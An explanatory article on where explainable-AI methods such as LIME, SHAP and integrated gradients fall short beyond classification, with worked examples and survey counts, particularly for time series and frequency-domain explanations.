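# Limits of explanation methods by data type and task

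## What an explanation method needs from a problem

Explanation methods identify what a trained machine-learning model's output depended on. People want them because many accurate models are too large to read. A deep neural network can perform millions or billions of operations to turn one input into one output. A bank that scores loan applications with such a network can see the score but cannot directly see whether the applicant's income, debt or postcode produced it. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI.

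A model here is a function that takes an input and returns an output. A training procedure sets its internal numbers by fitting them to example data. The features of an input are the units that an explanation can mention, such as the columns of a table, the words of an email or the regions of a photo. A label is the known correct answer attached to a training example, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" for a past loan.

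In classification, the model picks one of a fixed set of classes, as when a mail program sorts messages into spam and not spam. Regression returns a number, such as the sale price of a house. Forecasting predicts later values from earlier ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last month's. Models for all three tasks learn from known answers. Clustering and anomaly detection usually have no known answers to learn from, so they count as unsupervised learning. A supermarket might use clustering to find groups of customers with similar shopping habits without defining the groups beforehand, and a card company might use anomaly detection to flag a payment that looks unlike a customer's earlier ones.

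The best-known explanation methods developed around classification. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) formally defined the problem as a special case of classification, and they knew of no work on interpreting models for data other than tables, images and texts. Four methods from that tradition recur throughout the literature.

### LIME

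*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is based on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost linearly close to a single input.

To explain why a filter marked an email as spam, LIME splits the email into words and makes a few thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted. It runs the filter on every copy and records the spam probability. Then it fits a linear model to those results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The model has one coefficient per word, and those coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the word raised the spam probability.

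In symbols, let x be the original input, z an altered copy, z′ the string of ones and zeros recording which words the copy kept, f the model and g the linear surrogate (the simple stand-in that imitates f). LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),  with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where the sum runs over all the copies. D is a distance, σ controls how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the explanation short. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of words.

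"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, shows the method's appeal with a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, which looks fine, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

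The random copies are also a weak point. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists instability among the recurring complaints, since repeated runs on the same input can produce different explanations. Another is poor faithfulness, meaning that the linear surrogate may not match what the model computes, even near the input.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's gains among its cooperating members. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the members and the model's output as the gain.

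Suppose a loan model returns an approval score. The score is 0.30 when no features are known, which is the average over all applicants. It is 0.50 when only this applicant's income is known, 0.20 when only the debt is known, and 0.46 when both are known. The two features together therefore raise the score by 0.16. The amount credited to income depends on which feature is added first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders.

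| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.46 − 0.20 = 0.26 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.23 | −0.07 |

Income gets 0.23, debt gets −0.07, and the two sum to 0.16. Income adds 0.06 more when the debt is already known. The averaging splits this interaction evenly between the two features, so a reader who sees only the final numbers can't tell it was there.

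For n features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions equal 1/2, so the formula gives the same values as the table.

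*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. The paper also proved that, among explanations that are a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties at once: the numbers add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when its contribution to the model rises or stays the same.

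Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features, and twenty features already have over a million subsets. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at around 15 or 20 inputs for most problems. Software therefore uses only a sample of the subsets. One popular variant, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights, chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

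### Gradient saliency

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. Gradient saliency also needs enough access to the model's internals to compute the gradient of an output, which lists how fast the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Neural-network software already computes gradients during training, so computing them for an explanation takes little extra work.

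Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to image classifiers. They start from the class score S(I), the number that the network gives to one class for an image I. Around a particular image I₀ they replace the network with its best linear approximation:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,  where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w belongs to one colour channel of one pixel. For each pixel, the method takes the largest absolute value across the channels and draws the result as a map. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the class score most.

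Gradient saliency can miss a feature that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency would give no importance to the only feature, although moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

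### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to collect gradients along a whole path instead of at its end. One first picks a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information. Then one walks in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In the tiny network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5 and the distance is 2, and multiplying them gives the feature its full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, usually to within 5% using 20 to 300 steps. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for images, and for text it uses zeros in place of the word embeddings, the vectors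 that stand for words inside the network.

SHAP and integrated gradients both rest on lists of desirable properties, but they can give different answers. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, which determines the minimum. The Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, also report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they prove new versions from different sets of axioms.

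### Five requirements

Under the different mathematics, these methods take much the same things for granted. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found a common skeleton in 26 methods, LIME and SHAP among them: each removes features in some way, watches some output of the model, and sums up the effect. A usable explanation also needs a point of comparison and some way to tell whether it is right. Classifiers of tables, images and texts meet all five needs roughly like this:

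| Requirement | Tables | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features a person can read | Columns | Superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) | Words |
| A way to remove a feature | Column average, or values from other rows | Grey, black or blurred patch | Deleted word or placeholder |
| One number to explain | Class score | Class score | Class score |
| Something to compare it with | Decision boundary or average score | Decision boundary or score of a black image | Decision boundary or score of an all-zero input |
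| A way to check the result | What specialists expect of each column | Regions that people have marked | Phrases that people know to matter |

**Readable features.** An explanation can use different features from the ones the model computes with, as long as people can understand them. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME this way. A text classifier may compute with embeddings that people can't interpret, but LIME explains its predictions by the presence or absence of words. This works because people already agree on what a word or a patch of an image (a superpixel) is. It can still fail, as in their example of a model that calls sepia-toned photos "retro". The sepia covers the whole photo, so no single superpixel is responsible for the prediction, and an explanation made of superpixels can't express the reason.

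**Removal.** Most models need every input to run, so one can't just leave a feature out. Covert and colleagues catalogue the workarounds, which include setting the feature to zero or a default value, blurring it, averaging the output over values from other examples, and training a separate model for every subset of features. All of these only approximate real absence. Blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a readable text that means the opposite. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in integrated gradients is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat's fur gets no credit however much the network relies on it.

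Plain gradient saliency is the exception. It measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input instead of removing parts of it, so it needs inputs that can vary continuously.

An explanation method needs a single number to explain. A photo classifier with 1,000 classes returns 1,000 scores, and each of the four methods explains one at a time, typically the score of the winning class. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that a user can choose which output to explain only because each output has a label. Even in classification, it matters whether the method explains a class's score or its probability. When generating images that maximise a class, Simonyan and colleagues found that the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen, so they used the raw class score instead. The same arithmetic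 applies to any explanation of a probability.

An explanation method needs a reference point, because an attribution accounts for the difference between two outputs. In classification, if f(x) is the evidence for a class, the natural reference is the decision boundary, f(x) = 0, where the evidence for and against the class is balanced. Letzgus and colleagues note that people naturally explain classifiers relative to this boundary (a predicted price has no such natural zero). For a linear model, the attribution for feature i is then wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), where x̃ is a point on the boundary.

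But the standard tools don't necessarily compare the output with the decision boundary. SHAP compares it with the average output, and integrated gradients with the output at the baseline. In the loan example, suppose the bank approves applicants who score above 0.50. It refuses this applicant, who scored 0.46, yet the Shapley values sum to +0.16 because the average applicant scores 0.30. Someone who wants to know why the bank refused needs an explanation of the missing 0.04, while SHAP by default explains why the applicant scored 0.16 above average.

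**A check.** This is the least well met of the five needs, even on the problems that best suit explanation methods. Some checks are internal to the method. Users of integrated gradients can test whether the attributions sum to the correct total, and users of LIME can measure how closely the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies. Neither check shows that removing a feature made sense.

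For images, researchers often compare explanations with regions that people have marked. Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photos. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is impressive given that their network was trained only to classify images, while the winner's system was trained on object locations. But the competition measured whether the map finds the object, and a network may well use something else in the image. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlights both a butterfly and the leaf it is sitting on. If the network did use the leaf, an explanation that highlighted only the butterfly would match the human markings better but be less faithful.

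One way to test an explanation of an image classifier's output is to alter the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the class score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues worried that the score might drop because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. None of the empirical tests they could think of could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data, so they turned to axioms.

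### When removal creates impossible inputs

These side effects also occur in tables. Filling one column with values from other rows, regardless of what else is in the row, produces some rows that describe things that can't exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. The model still returns a number for such rows. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) explains that shuffling values freely pushes the model into regions where it has no data and its outputs are guesswork.

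SHAP's definition uses the expected output given the known features, so missing features should be filled in with values that fit the known ones. That expectation is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee offer the simplifying assumption that features are independent. SHAP's usual shortcut relies on this assumption and fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so the values may not fit together.

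Borgonovo and colleagues used the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 entries with 13 features and an average house value of about 22.5. Their linear regression with interaction terms explained about 92% of the variance on test data. For house 63, it predicted 6.0, against a true value of 8.8, but the SHAP value of the tax feature was 448. The model had predicted a price of −1000 for one of the artificial inputs used to compute that SHAP value. Since SHAP values must sum to the difference between the prediction and the average, the other twelve features must together contribute about −465. The explanation meets this requirement but is useless to anyone who wants to understand the price.

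Free shuffling also distorted the ranking of features. Each feature's importance was the increase in the model's error after its column was shuffled. ZN ranked first, with an importance of about 220, but this fell to about 0.72 when replacement values had to fit the rest of the row.

The damage depends on the model. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was affected much less on the housing data. This makes sense because its predictions are averages of prices in the training data and so can never reach −1000. But in a synthetic test with ten features, two of them strongly correlated, free shuffling raised the forest's importance scores for the correlated pair when the correct values had gone down.

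The obvious fix is to replace removed features with realistic values. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over such values is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the rules of probability, but they acknowledge that it is difficult in practice. It requires learning a second model, of how the features vary together, which introduces its own errors.

Using realistic replacements also changes what the explanation measures. In the synthetic test, the true formula gives the two correlated features and the three uncorrelated ones the same coefficient, 1. With realistic replacements, the correct importance of each uncorrelated feature is 0.18, but that of each correlated feature is only about 0.03 because its partner carries most of the same information. An engineer debugging the formula would probably want all five features to come out equal, while a bank deciding which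 questions to drop from its application form would want the lower figure for the correlated features.

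## What published methods and software cover

Classifiers of tables, images and texts meet the five requirements most easily, and most published work is about them. Guidotti and colleagues' 2018 definitions allow real numbers as a model's input, but the output must be a label from a set of booleans, integers or strings, so a model that predicts a temperature of 21.4 degrees doesn't fit. They also noted gaps in the literature, including sequences, data spread over space and time, and complex networks.

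Researchers have since worked on all of these, though on a much smaller scale.

### Counts of papers

The best count of new methods comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers published at twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". After screening, they had 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 63% dealt with classification, 10% with regression, 9% with recommendation, 3% with clustering and 1% (about three papers) with anomaly detection.

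The smallest figures may be too low. Nauta and colleagues added clustering and anomaly detection as categories only after the main review, and they warn that they may have missed cases. A title search also misses papers that describe their clusters as "describable" or "transparent". But even if the true share of clustering were three times as high, it would still be below 10%.

Papers that apply existing methods show a similar pattern. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) reviewed 512 journal articles published between January 2021 and February 2024, on subjects from cancer diagnosis to credit risk. Classification accounted for 70%, regression for 21%, clustering for 4% and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good actions) for 1%. Regression's share is twice as large among applications as among new methods. The comparison is loose because the two samples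 cover different years and venues, but we would expect this gap if people with regression problems mostly borrow methods built for classifiers.

Healthcare studies focus even more heavily on classification. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and found 82 studies in which people assessed explanations of a real model's predictions. Those studies used 92 classification models, 11 regression models and one ranking model.

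The mix of data types varies more than the mix of tasks:

| Data type | New methods, 2014–2020 (Nauta and colleagues) | Healthcare user studies, to May 2024 (Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 41% | 27 of 82 (33%) |
| Text | 31% | 4 (5%) |
| Tables | 22% | 35 (43%) |
| Time series | 13% | 12 (15%) |
| Graphs | 10% | 7 (9%) |
| User-item data | 10% | not a category |
| Video | 2% | 8 (10%) |
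| Audio | not a category | 1 (1%) |

A paper can count towards several types, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Recommender systems learn from user-item data, which record who bought or rated each product.

Images and text lead the first column partly because of the conferences Nauta and colleagues searched. Two of the twelve, CVPR and ICCV, are about computer vision, and a third, ACL, is about language. Those three supplied 80 of the 361 papers in the wider set, which also includes papers that only apply or test existing methods. In healthcare, tables are more common than images, and text is almost absent.

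Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues counted twelve of the 82 healthcare studies as time series, but eight of those used raw electronic health records, which they also counted as tables. Only four studies used time series alone.

### Counts of software

In December 2022, Le, Nauta and colleagues searched for software toolkits that can evaluate explanations. They reported 17 in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), including general explanation libraries, such as Captum and AIX360, that also offer some evaluation. Eleven toolkits supported images, nine supported tables, one supported graphs and one supported time series. None supported video or user-item data.

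The toolkits also covered a narrow range of explanations, with 13 of the 17 able to evaluate only feature importance scores, heatmaps or both. Le and colleagues examined 86 implementations of evaluation metrics across all the toolkits, and none explicitly supported time series. A toolkit could therefore accept time series but have no metric that its makers had declared suitable for them.

Three years later the situation had improved, at least for classifying time series, such as labelling a heart recording as healthy or not. For *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, the main site for open-source code, on 5 December 2025 and narrowed 750 entries to six libraries. The table counts the methods and metrics in each library, including any taken from another library.

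| Library | Explanation methods | Made for time series | Evaluation metrics | Made for time series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 26 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| time_interpret | 18 | 9 | 17 | 2 |
| TSInterpret | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| XTSC-Bench | 16 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| SIGN-XAI-2 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tsCaptum | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the libraries overlap, the table contains only 51 different methods and 52 different metrics. Sixteen of the methods and two of the metrics were made for time series. The most popular library, Quantus, takes all 26 of its methods from Captum and two other general libraries, and none of them was designed for time series. tsCaptum wraps five Captum methods and groups neighbouring time steps into chunks to save computation.

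Peter and colleagues compare their six libraries with the one that Le and colleagues had found. Much of the increase comes from a change in the inclusion rules. Le and colleagues left out any toolkit without an evaluation metric, which would exclude TSInterpret (already public in 2022), SIGN-XAI-2 and tsCaptum. Under that rule, the count rises from one to three.

All six libraries are for classification. Peter and colleagues add that explanation researchers have given even less attention to forecasting and anomaly detection, despite the practical importance of these tasks.

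### Why the work is concentrated

Classification is far ahead of other tasks in all three reviews, at 63%, 70% and about 88%, even though the data types differ a good deal between AI conferences and hospitals. One plausible reason is that a classifier already produces a single meaningful number, the class score, for a method to explain. Another is that most people use machine learning for classification. None of the three reviews measures how common classification is among models that nobody has tried to explain, so the counts can't distinguish between these reasons.

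There is better evidence that ease of inspection matters. Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the papers introducing a method supported it only with anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look right. Such evidence convinces readers only if they can judge the examples. Anyone can see whether a heatmap highlights the cat in a photo. Peter and colleagues contrast this with a recording of a spoken digit, whose raw waveform means little even to a specialist. Researchers who want a convincing figure therefore have good reason to choose photos.

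This motive has not been shown to be the cause. A direct test would check whether image papers rely on examples more than time-series papers do. Specialists can also read some time series by eye, as cardiologists do with heart recordings every day.

Researchers who classify time series have two well-established public collections, the UCR archive with 128 datasets and the UEA archive with 30, so a lack of training data was not what held back research on explaining these classifiers.

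Datasets with known correct explanations are much scarcer, and most aren't for images either. The toolkits that Le and colleagues studied included five such datasets for graph classification, four for reading comprehension, two for classification of tables, and one each for image classification and regression. All the graph datasets came from one toolkit, GraphXAI, so a single team can fill a gap of this kind. For time series, every dataset with known explanations that Peter and colleagues found was synthetic, and they doubt how well such data represent real recordings.

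The remaining candidate is demand for reasons behind individual decisions. Guidotti and colleagues motivate their survey with credit scores, insurance risk and health, and with the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. They read it as giving people, to some extent, a right to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions, though they note that lawyers disagree about its scope. The counts reflect this demand. Single outcomes are what 64% of the method papers explain, while 53% of the application papers explain only single predictions and another 29% also explain the whole model. Of the 82 healthcare studies, 50 aim to support a decision.

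But this explains the focus on single predictions better than the focus on classification, since an insurance premium is also an individual decision, and it is a number. The timing also weakens the legal version of the argument, because gradient saliency for image classifiers dates from 2013 and the GDPR took effect in 2018.

### Do model-agnostic methods already cover everything?

These counts may reflect what researchers chose to demonstrate more than what the methods can do. LIME and Kernel SHAP are model-agnostic, meaning that they need only a model's inputs and outputs. If they accept any function, they should also work on forecasting models and on procedures that assign customers to groups.

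The objection is partly right for regression, because the Shapley formula needs a number for each set of known features, and a predicted price is a number. SHAP is the most used method in the healthcare studies, and SHAP and LIME are the most common methods for explaining single predictions in the 512 application articles. People run them on many kinds of problems, but this doesn't show that the explanations are good. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* found that more than 58% of the articles didn't evaluate their explanations.

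An explanation method that accepts any function can still return attributions that depend on arbitrary choices, such as how clusters are numbered. Suppose a shop's software sorts its customers into three equally large groups numbered 1, 2 and 3. The average group number is 2, so for a customer in group 3, SHAP run on the group number returns attributions that sum to 3 − 2 = +1. Swapping the numbers of groups 2 and 3 changes that sum to 2 − 2 = 0, even though the groups still contain the same people.

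SHAP ran without an error both times, but the number it explained has no meaning as a quantity. The user can replace it with a number that does, such as the customer's distance from the centre of the group. Choosing that number is the hard part, and SHAP leaves it to the user. This step is easy to miss with classifiers because their scores already measure something.

A "model-agnostic" method is meant to work with any type of model, but not necessarily with any type of data. Nauta and colleagues recorded the two claims separately and found that 15% of the method papers claimed to handle any type of model, but only 6% claimed to handle any type of data. Someone still has to define the features and choose what should replace a missing one. For a table, the columns provide a default, but for a graph or a long recording, these choices can determine the result.

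*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compared explanation methods on artificial problems where the correct explanation is known. It reports that on time series, Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose method that alters the input, did substantially worse than every other method. Methods that mask whole stretches of the series suited the task well, so altering the input can work on such data.

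Images are the best-supported data type, but even a method that accepts them may explain them incorrectly. On simple black-and-white images, integrated gradients, plain gradients and DeepLIFT performed best on one measure, but a second measure showed that all three failed to credit the right parts of the object. DeepLIFT traces the difference from a baseline back through a network's layers.

### When two libraries disagree

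A library that lists a data type as supported may still not give dependable explanations for it. Peter and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish recordings of healthy hearts from those with right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The network classified about 97% of the test recordings correctly. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients in two of the six libraries, TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2, using the same all-zero baseline and 50 steps along the path in both.

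The two sets of explanations agreed poorly. Peter and colleagues compared them on 443 recordings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was −0.14, and no recording reached 0.5. They also compared the 5% of points that each library ranked highest. On average, only 26% of the points that appeared on either list appeared on both.

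Because integrated gradients is a formula, two correct implementations should agree, apart from small approximation errors, when they use the same model, output, baseline and number of steps. A gap this wide means that at least one library was computing something else. In the example Peter and colleagues show, only SIGN-XAI-2 highlighted the M-shaped wave that cardiologists use to recognise the condition. That makes its explanation more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the network relied on the wave.

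The problem may not be widespread. Peter and colleagues could compare only five methods across the two libraries, and the other four, including plain saliency, gave identical explanations once the settings matched. But for the fifth, a user with only one of the libraries installed would have seen a tidy picture, with no warning that the other library would have produced a different one.

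## Time series: what counts as a feature and how to remove it

Even if the two libraries had agreed about the heart recordings, they would have given users one attribution for every instant of the signal. A time series is an ordered list of measurements, and a single measurement rarely means much by itself. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows a heartbeat in which two samples have the same height but belong to different parts of the beat. Cardiologists interpret the parts: the P wave (the upper chambers activating), the QRS complex (the sharp spike from the lower chambers) and the T wave (the lower chambers recovering). Knowing that sample 137 was important doesn't tell them what about the beat mattered.

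The user therefore has to choose more meaningful features, and then decide what the series should look like without one of them.

### Windows, segments and named intervals

The simplest choice is to cut the series into slices of equal length and treat each slice as one feature. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) does this and runs Kernel SHAP on the slices. A wide slice can give a decisive slope and an irrelevant flat stretch a single shared attribution. Very narrow slices create more combinations than Kernel SHAP can sample well, so the attributions become inaccurate. The paper recommends manually finding the largest number of slices that keeps attributions stable from run to run.

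Equal slices can split a pattern across a boundary, whereas segmentation algorithms place boundaries where they detect a change in the signal. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared equal slices with seven such algorithms, using five datasets and four classifiers. Equal slices usually did as well or better, and the number of segments mattered more than the algorithm that placed them.

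The reason is that the algorithms produced segments of nearly equal length on most of the datasets, so the comparison shows little about what well-placed boundaries could achieve. The exception was a set of star brightness recordings from NASA's Kepler mission, where three algorithms produced very uneven segments. For one neural network, those three did better or worse than the others depending on which replacement values the quality test used.

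When segments differ in length, each segment's Shapley value also needs to be divided by its number of time points. If a segment of 30 points has a Shapley value of 0.6, giving every point 0.6 makes the segment's total 18. Papadeas and colleagues give each point 0.6/30 = 0.02 instead. This improved the scores of uneven segmentations and left those of equal slices practically unchanged.

In some fields, specialists have already marked where features begin and end. GRAIL's attributions for heartbeats matched the effect of removing a region much better with intervals that cardiologists had marked (a rank correlation of 0.83) than with intervals that software had found (0.50). But few signals come with such marks, and the engine and factory sensor data in the same experiments had none.

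### When the feature is a frequency

No way of dividing a recording into time segments helps explain a model that responds to a rhythm running through the whole recording. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a model that classifies the frequency of a single wave. All the peaks are alike, so no particular peak matters to the answer.

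Suppose a classifier separates 5 Hz waves (five cycles per second) from 8 Hz waves. Its score is the strength of the 5 Hz component minus the strength of the 8 Hz component, so a positive score means "5 Hz". The input is one second of signal, measured 100 times, with a 5 Hz wave of strength 1 and a faint 8 Hz wave of strength 0.3:

xₙ = cos(2π × 5n/100) + 0.3 cos(2π × 8n/100)

The score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zeros, gives time point n the attribution

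0.02 × xₙ × [cos(2π × 5n/100) − cos(2π × 8n/100)]

These hundred attributions sum to the score of 0.7, as they should, but none is larger than 0.028. They form a ripple across the whole second. If the recording starts slightly later, the ripple moves but the score stays at 0.7.

The Fourier transform rewrites the same signal as a sum of waves, here at whole-number frequencies from 0 to 50 Hz, without losing information. The attributions are then +1.0 for 5 Hz, −0.3 for 8 Hz and zero for the other 49 frequencies, which makes the classifier's reasoning easy to read.

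### Putting a transform in front of the model

The classifier in this example still takes time points as input. To get attributions for frequencies, we can put an inverse transform in front of it. Let T be a transform that turns a series x into components z, and let T⁻¹ turn z back into x. The combined model f(T⁻¹(z)) rebuilds the series from its components and runs the original classifier f on it. It gives the same output as f(x) without retraining, but an explanation method applied to it assigns attributions to the components.

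Vielhaben and colleagues call the added step a virtual inspection layer. They used it mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network one layer at a time. In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) turned the idea into a simple wrapper and applied it to nine existing explanation methods.

The Fourier transform adds a complication. It describes each frequency with a complex number, which records both how strong the wave is and where in its cycle it starts. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extended integrated gradients to handle this. Their cross-domain integrated gradients are

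IGᵢ(z) = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[ ∂(f∘T⁻¹)/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − ẑᵢ) ] dt

Here f∘T⁻¹ is the combined model, ẑ is the transformed baseline, Re takes the real part, and t runs along the straight line from ẑ to z. In effect, the formula applies ordinary integrated gradients to the real and imaginary parts of zᵢ and adds the results. The attributions add up to the correct total, and for real-valued transforms the formula reduces to the usual one.

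The frequency view can expose shortcuts that the time view hides. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to recordings of the spoken digit zero and trained a network on them. The network labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In the time view, the only sign of this shortcut was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency view, the relevance was below 50 Hz, where the noise was. They also examined a heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy. For 44.3% of the test beats, the most relevant frequency was 0 Hz, which is the signal's average level and not something cardiologists use.

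Trend and season components work in the same way, because they add up to the original series. Kechris and colleagues explained the forecasts that TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting network, made for a series with a known trend and season. In the forecast one step ahead, the trend contributed +7.5 and the season −1.96, close to the true values. Further ahead, the trend's contribution was off by 21% and the season's by 5.1%, so most of the forecast error came from the trend.

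Their numerical tests are harder to interpret. For a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. But a pulse signal has most of its strength in a few frequencies, so deleting 3% of them can remove far more of the signal than deleting 3% of time points. Their test on a seizure detector is more convincing because it makes comparisons within one domain. They split brain recordings into statistically independent sources. Keeping only the source with the highest attribution changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07, compared with 0.44 for a random source.

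The user still has to choose the transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice produces clean-looking maps that mislead. Explanations based on slices can mislead too. If a model uses only frequencies, replacing a slice that contains a spike still changes the frequencies, so the explanation marks the slice as important. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't know how the model works can't tell this artefact from a real effect.

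### The argument for showing two views

Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, argue that users often need both the time view and the frequency view. They start from the uncertainty principle, which is best known from quantum mechanics but also applies to signals. A click that lasts an instant contains every frequency, while a pure tone fills the whole recording. For a series of N samples, with N_t non-zero samples and N_f non-zero entries in its Fourier transform,

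N_t × N_f ≥ N

They apply this bound to attributions. Suppose the time map of a prediction highlights 10 of 500 time points, and the frequency map of the same prediction highlights 4 frequencies. The product is 40, far below 500, so the frequency map can't be the time map in another form. The two maps must be highlighting different things, and a user who gets only one of them misses something. Real maps contain few exact zeros, so the test in practice uses

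N_t × N_f ≥ N × (1 − (ε_t + ε_f))²

where N_t and N_f now count the highlighted entries and the two ε terms measure how much of each map lies outside them.

In one case, a network distinguished adults from newborns using heart and breathing signals. The time map highlighted an unusual shape, while the frequency map highlighted the average level, which differed considerably between the two groups in the training data. Someone with only the time map would not have known that the network used the average.

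How often the maps break the bound depends heavily on the method and the model. With ResNet, a common type of neural network, integrated gradients broke it for 95% of electricity demand forecasts but for none of the engine noise recordings in a dataset called FordA. Gradient saliency never broke it. LIME almost always broke it because it is designed to select only a few features, and Rezaei and colleagues set its results aside.

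A broken bound also doesn't prove that the model uses two features. For example, if a forecasting model repeats the last value of a smooth daily cycle, its time map highlights one point. Its frequency map highlights one wave, because the series contains no other, and a wave takes up two entries in the Fourier transform. The product is 2, so the maps break the bound, yet the model uses only the last value. This could explain some of the high rates for forecasts, where the latest value usually matters a lot. Showing both maps is still sensible, but the reader shouldn't count them as two separate reasons.

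### No value means "nothing"

People often replace a missing feature with zero. But they also often rescale each series to an average of zero before training, so a run of zeros looks like a signal staying at its average, which may well be informative.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, tested whether replacing values with zeros removes their information. They trained ROCKET, a fast classifier based on random filters, on 49 two-class datasets from the UCR and UEA archives and then gave it series made entirely of zeros. If zeros carried no information, the classifier should have been undecided, but on 42 of the datasets it was more than 95% confident in one of the classes.

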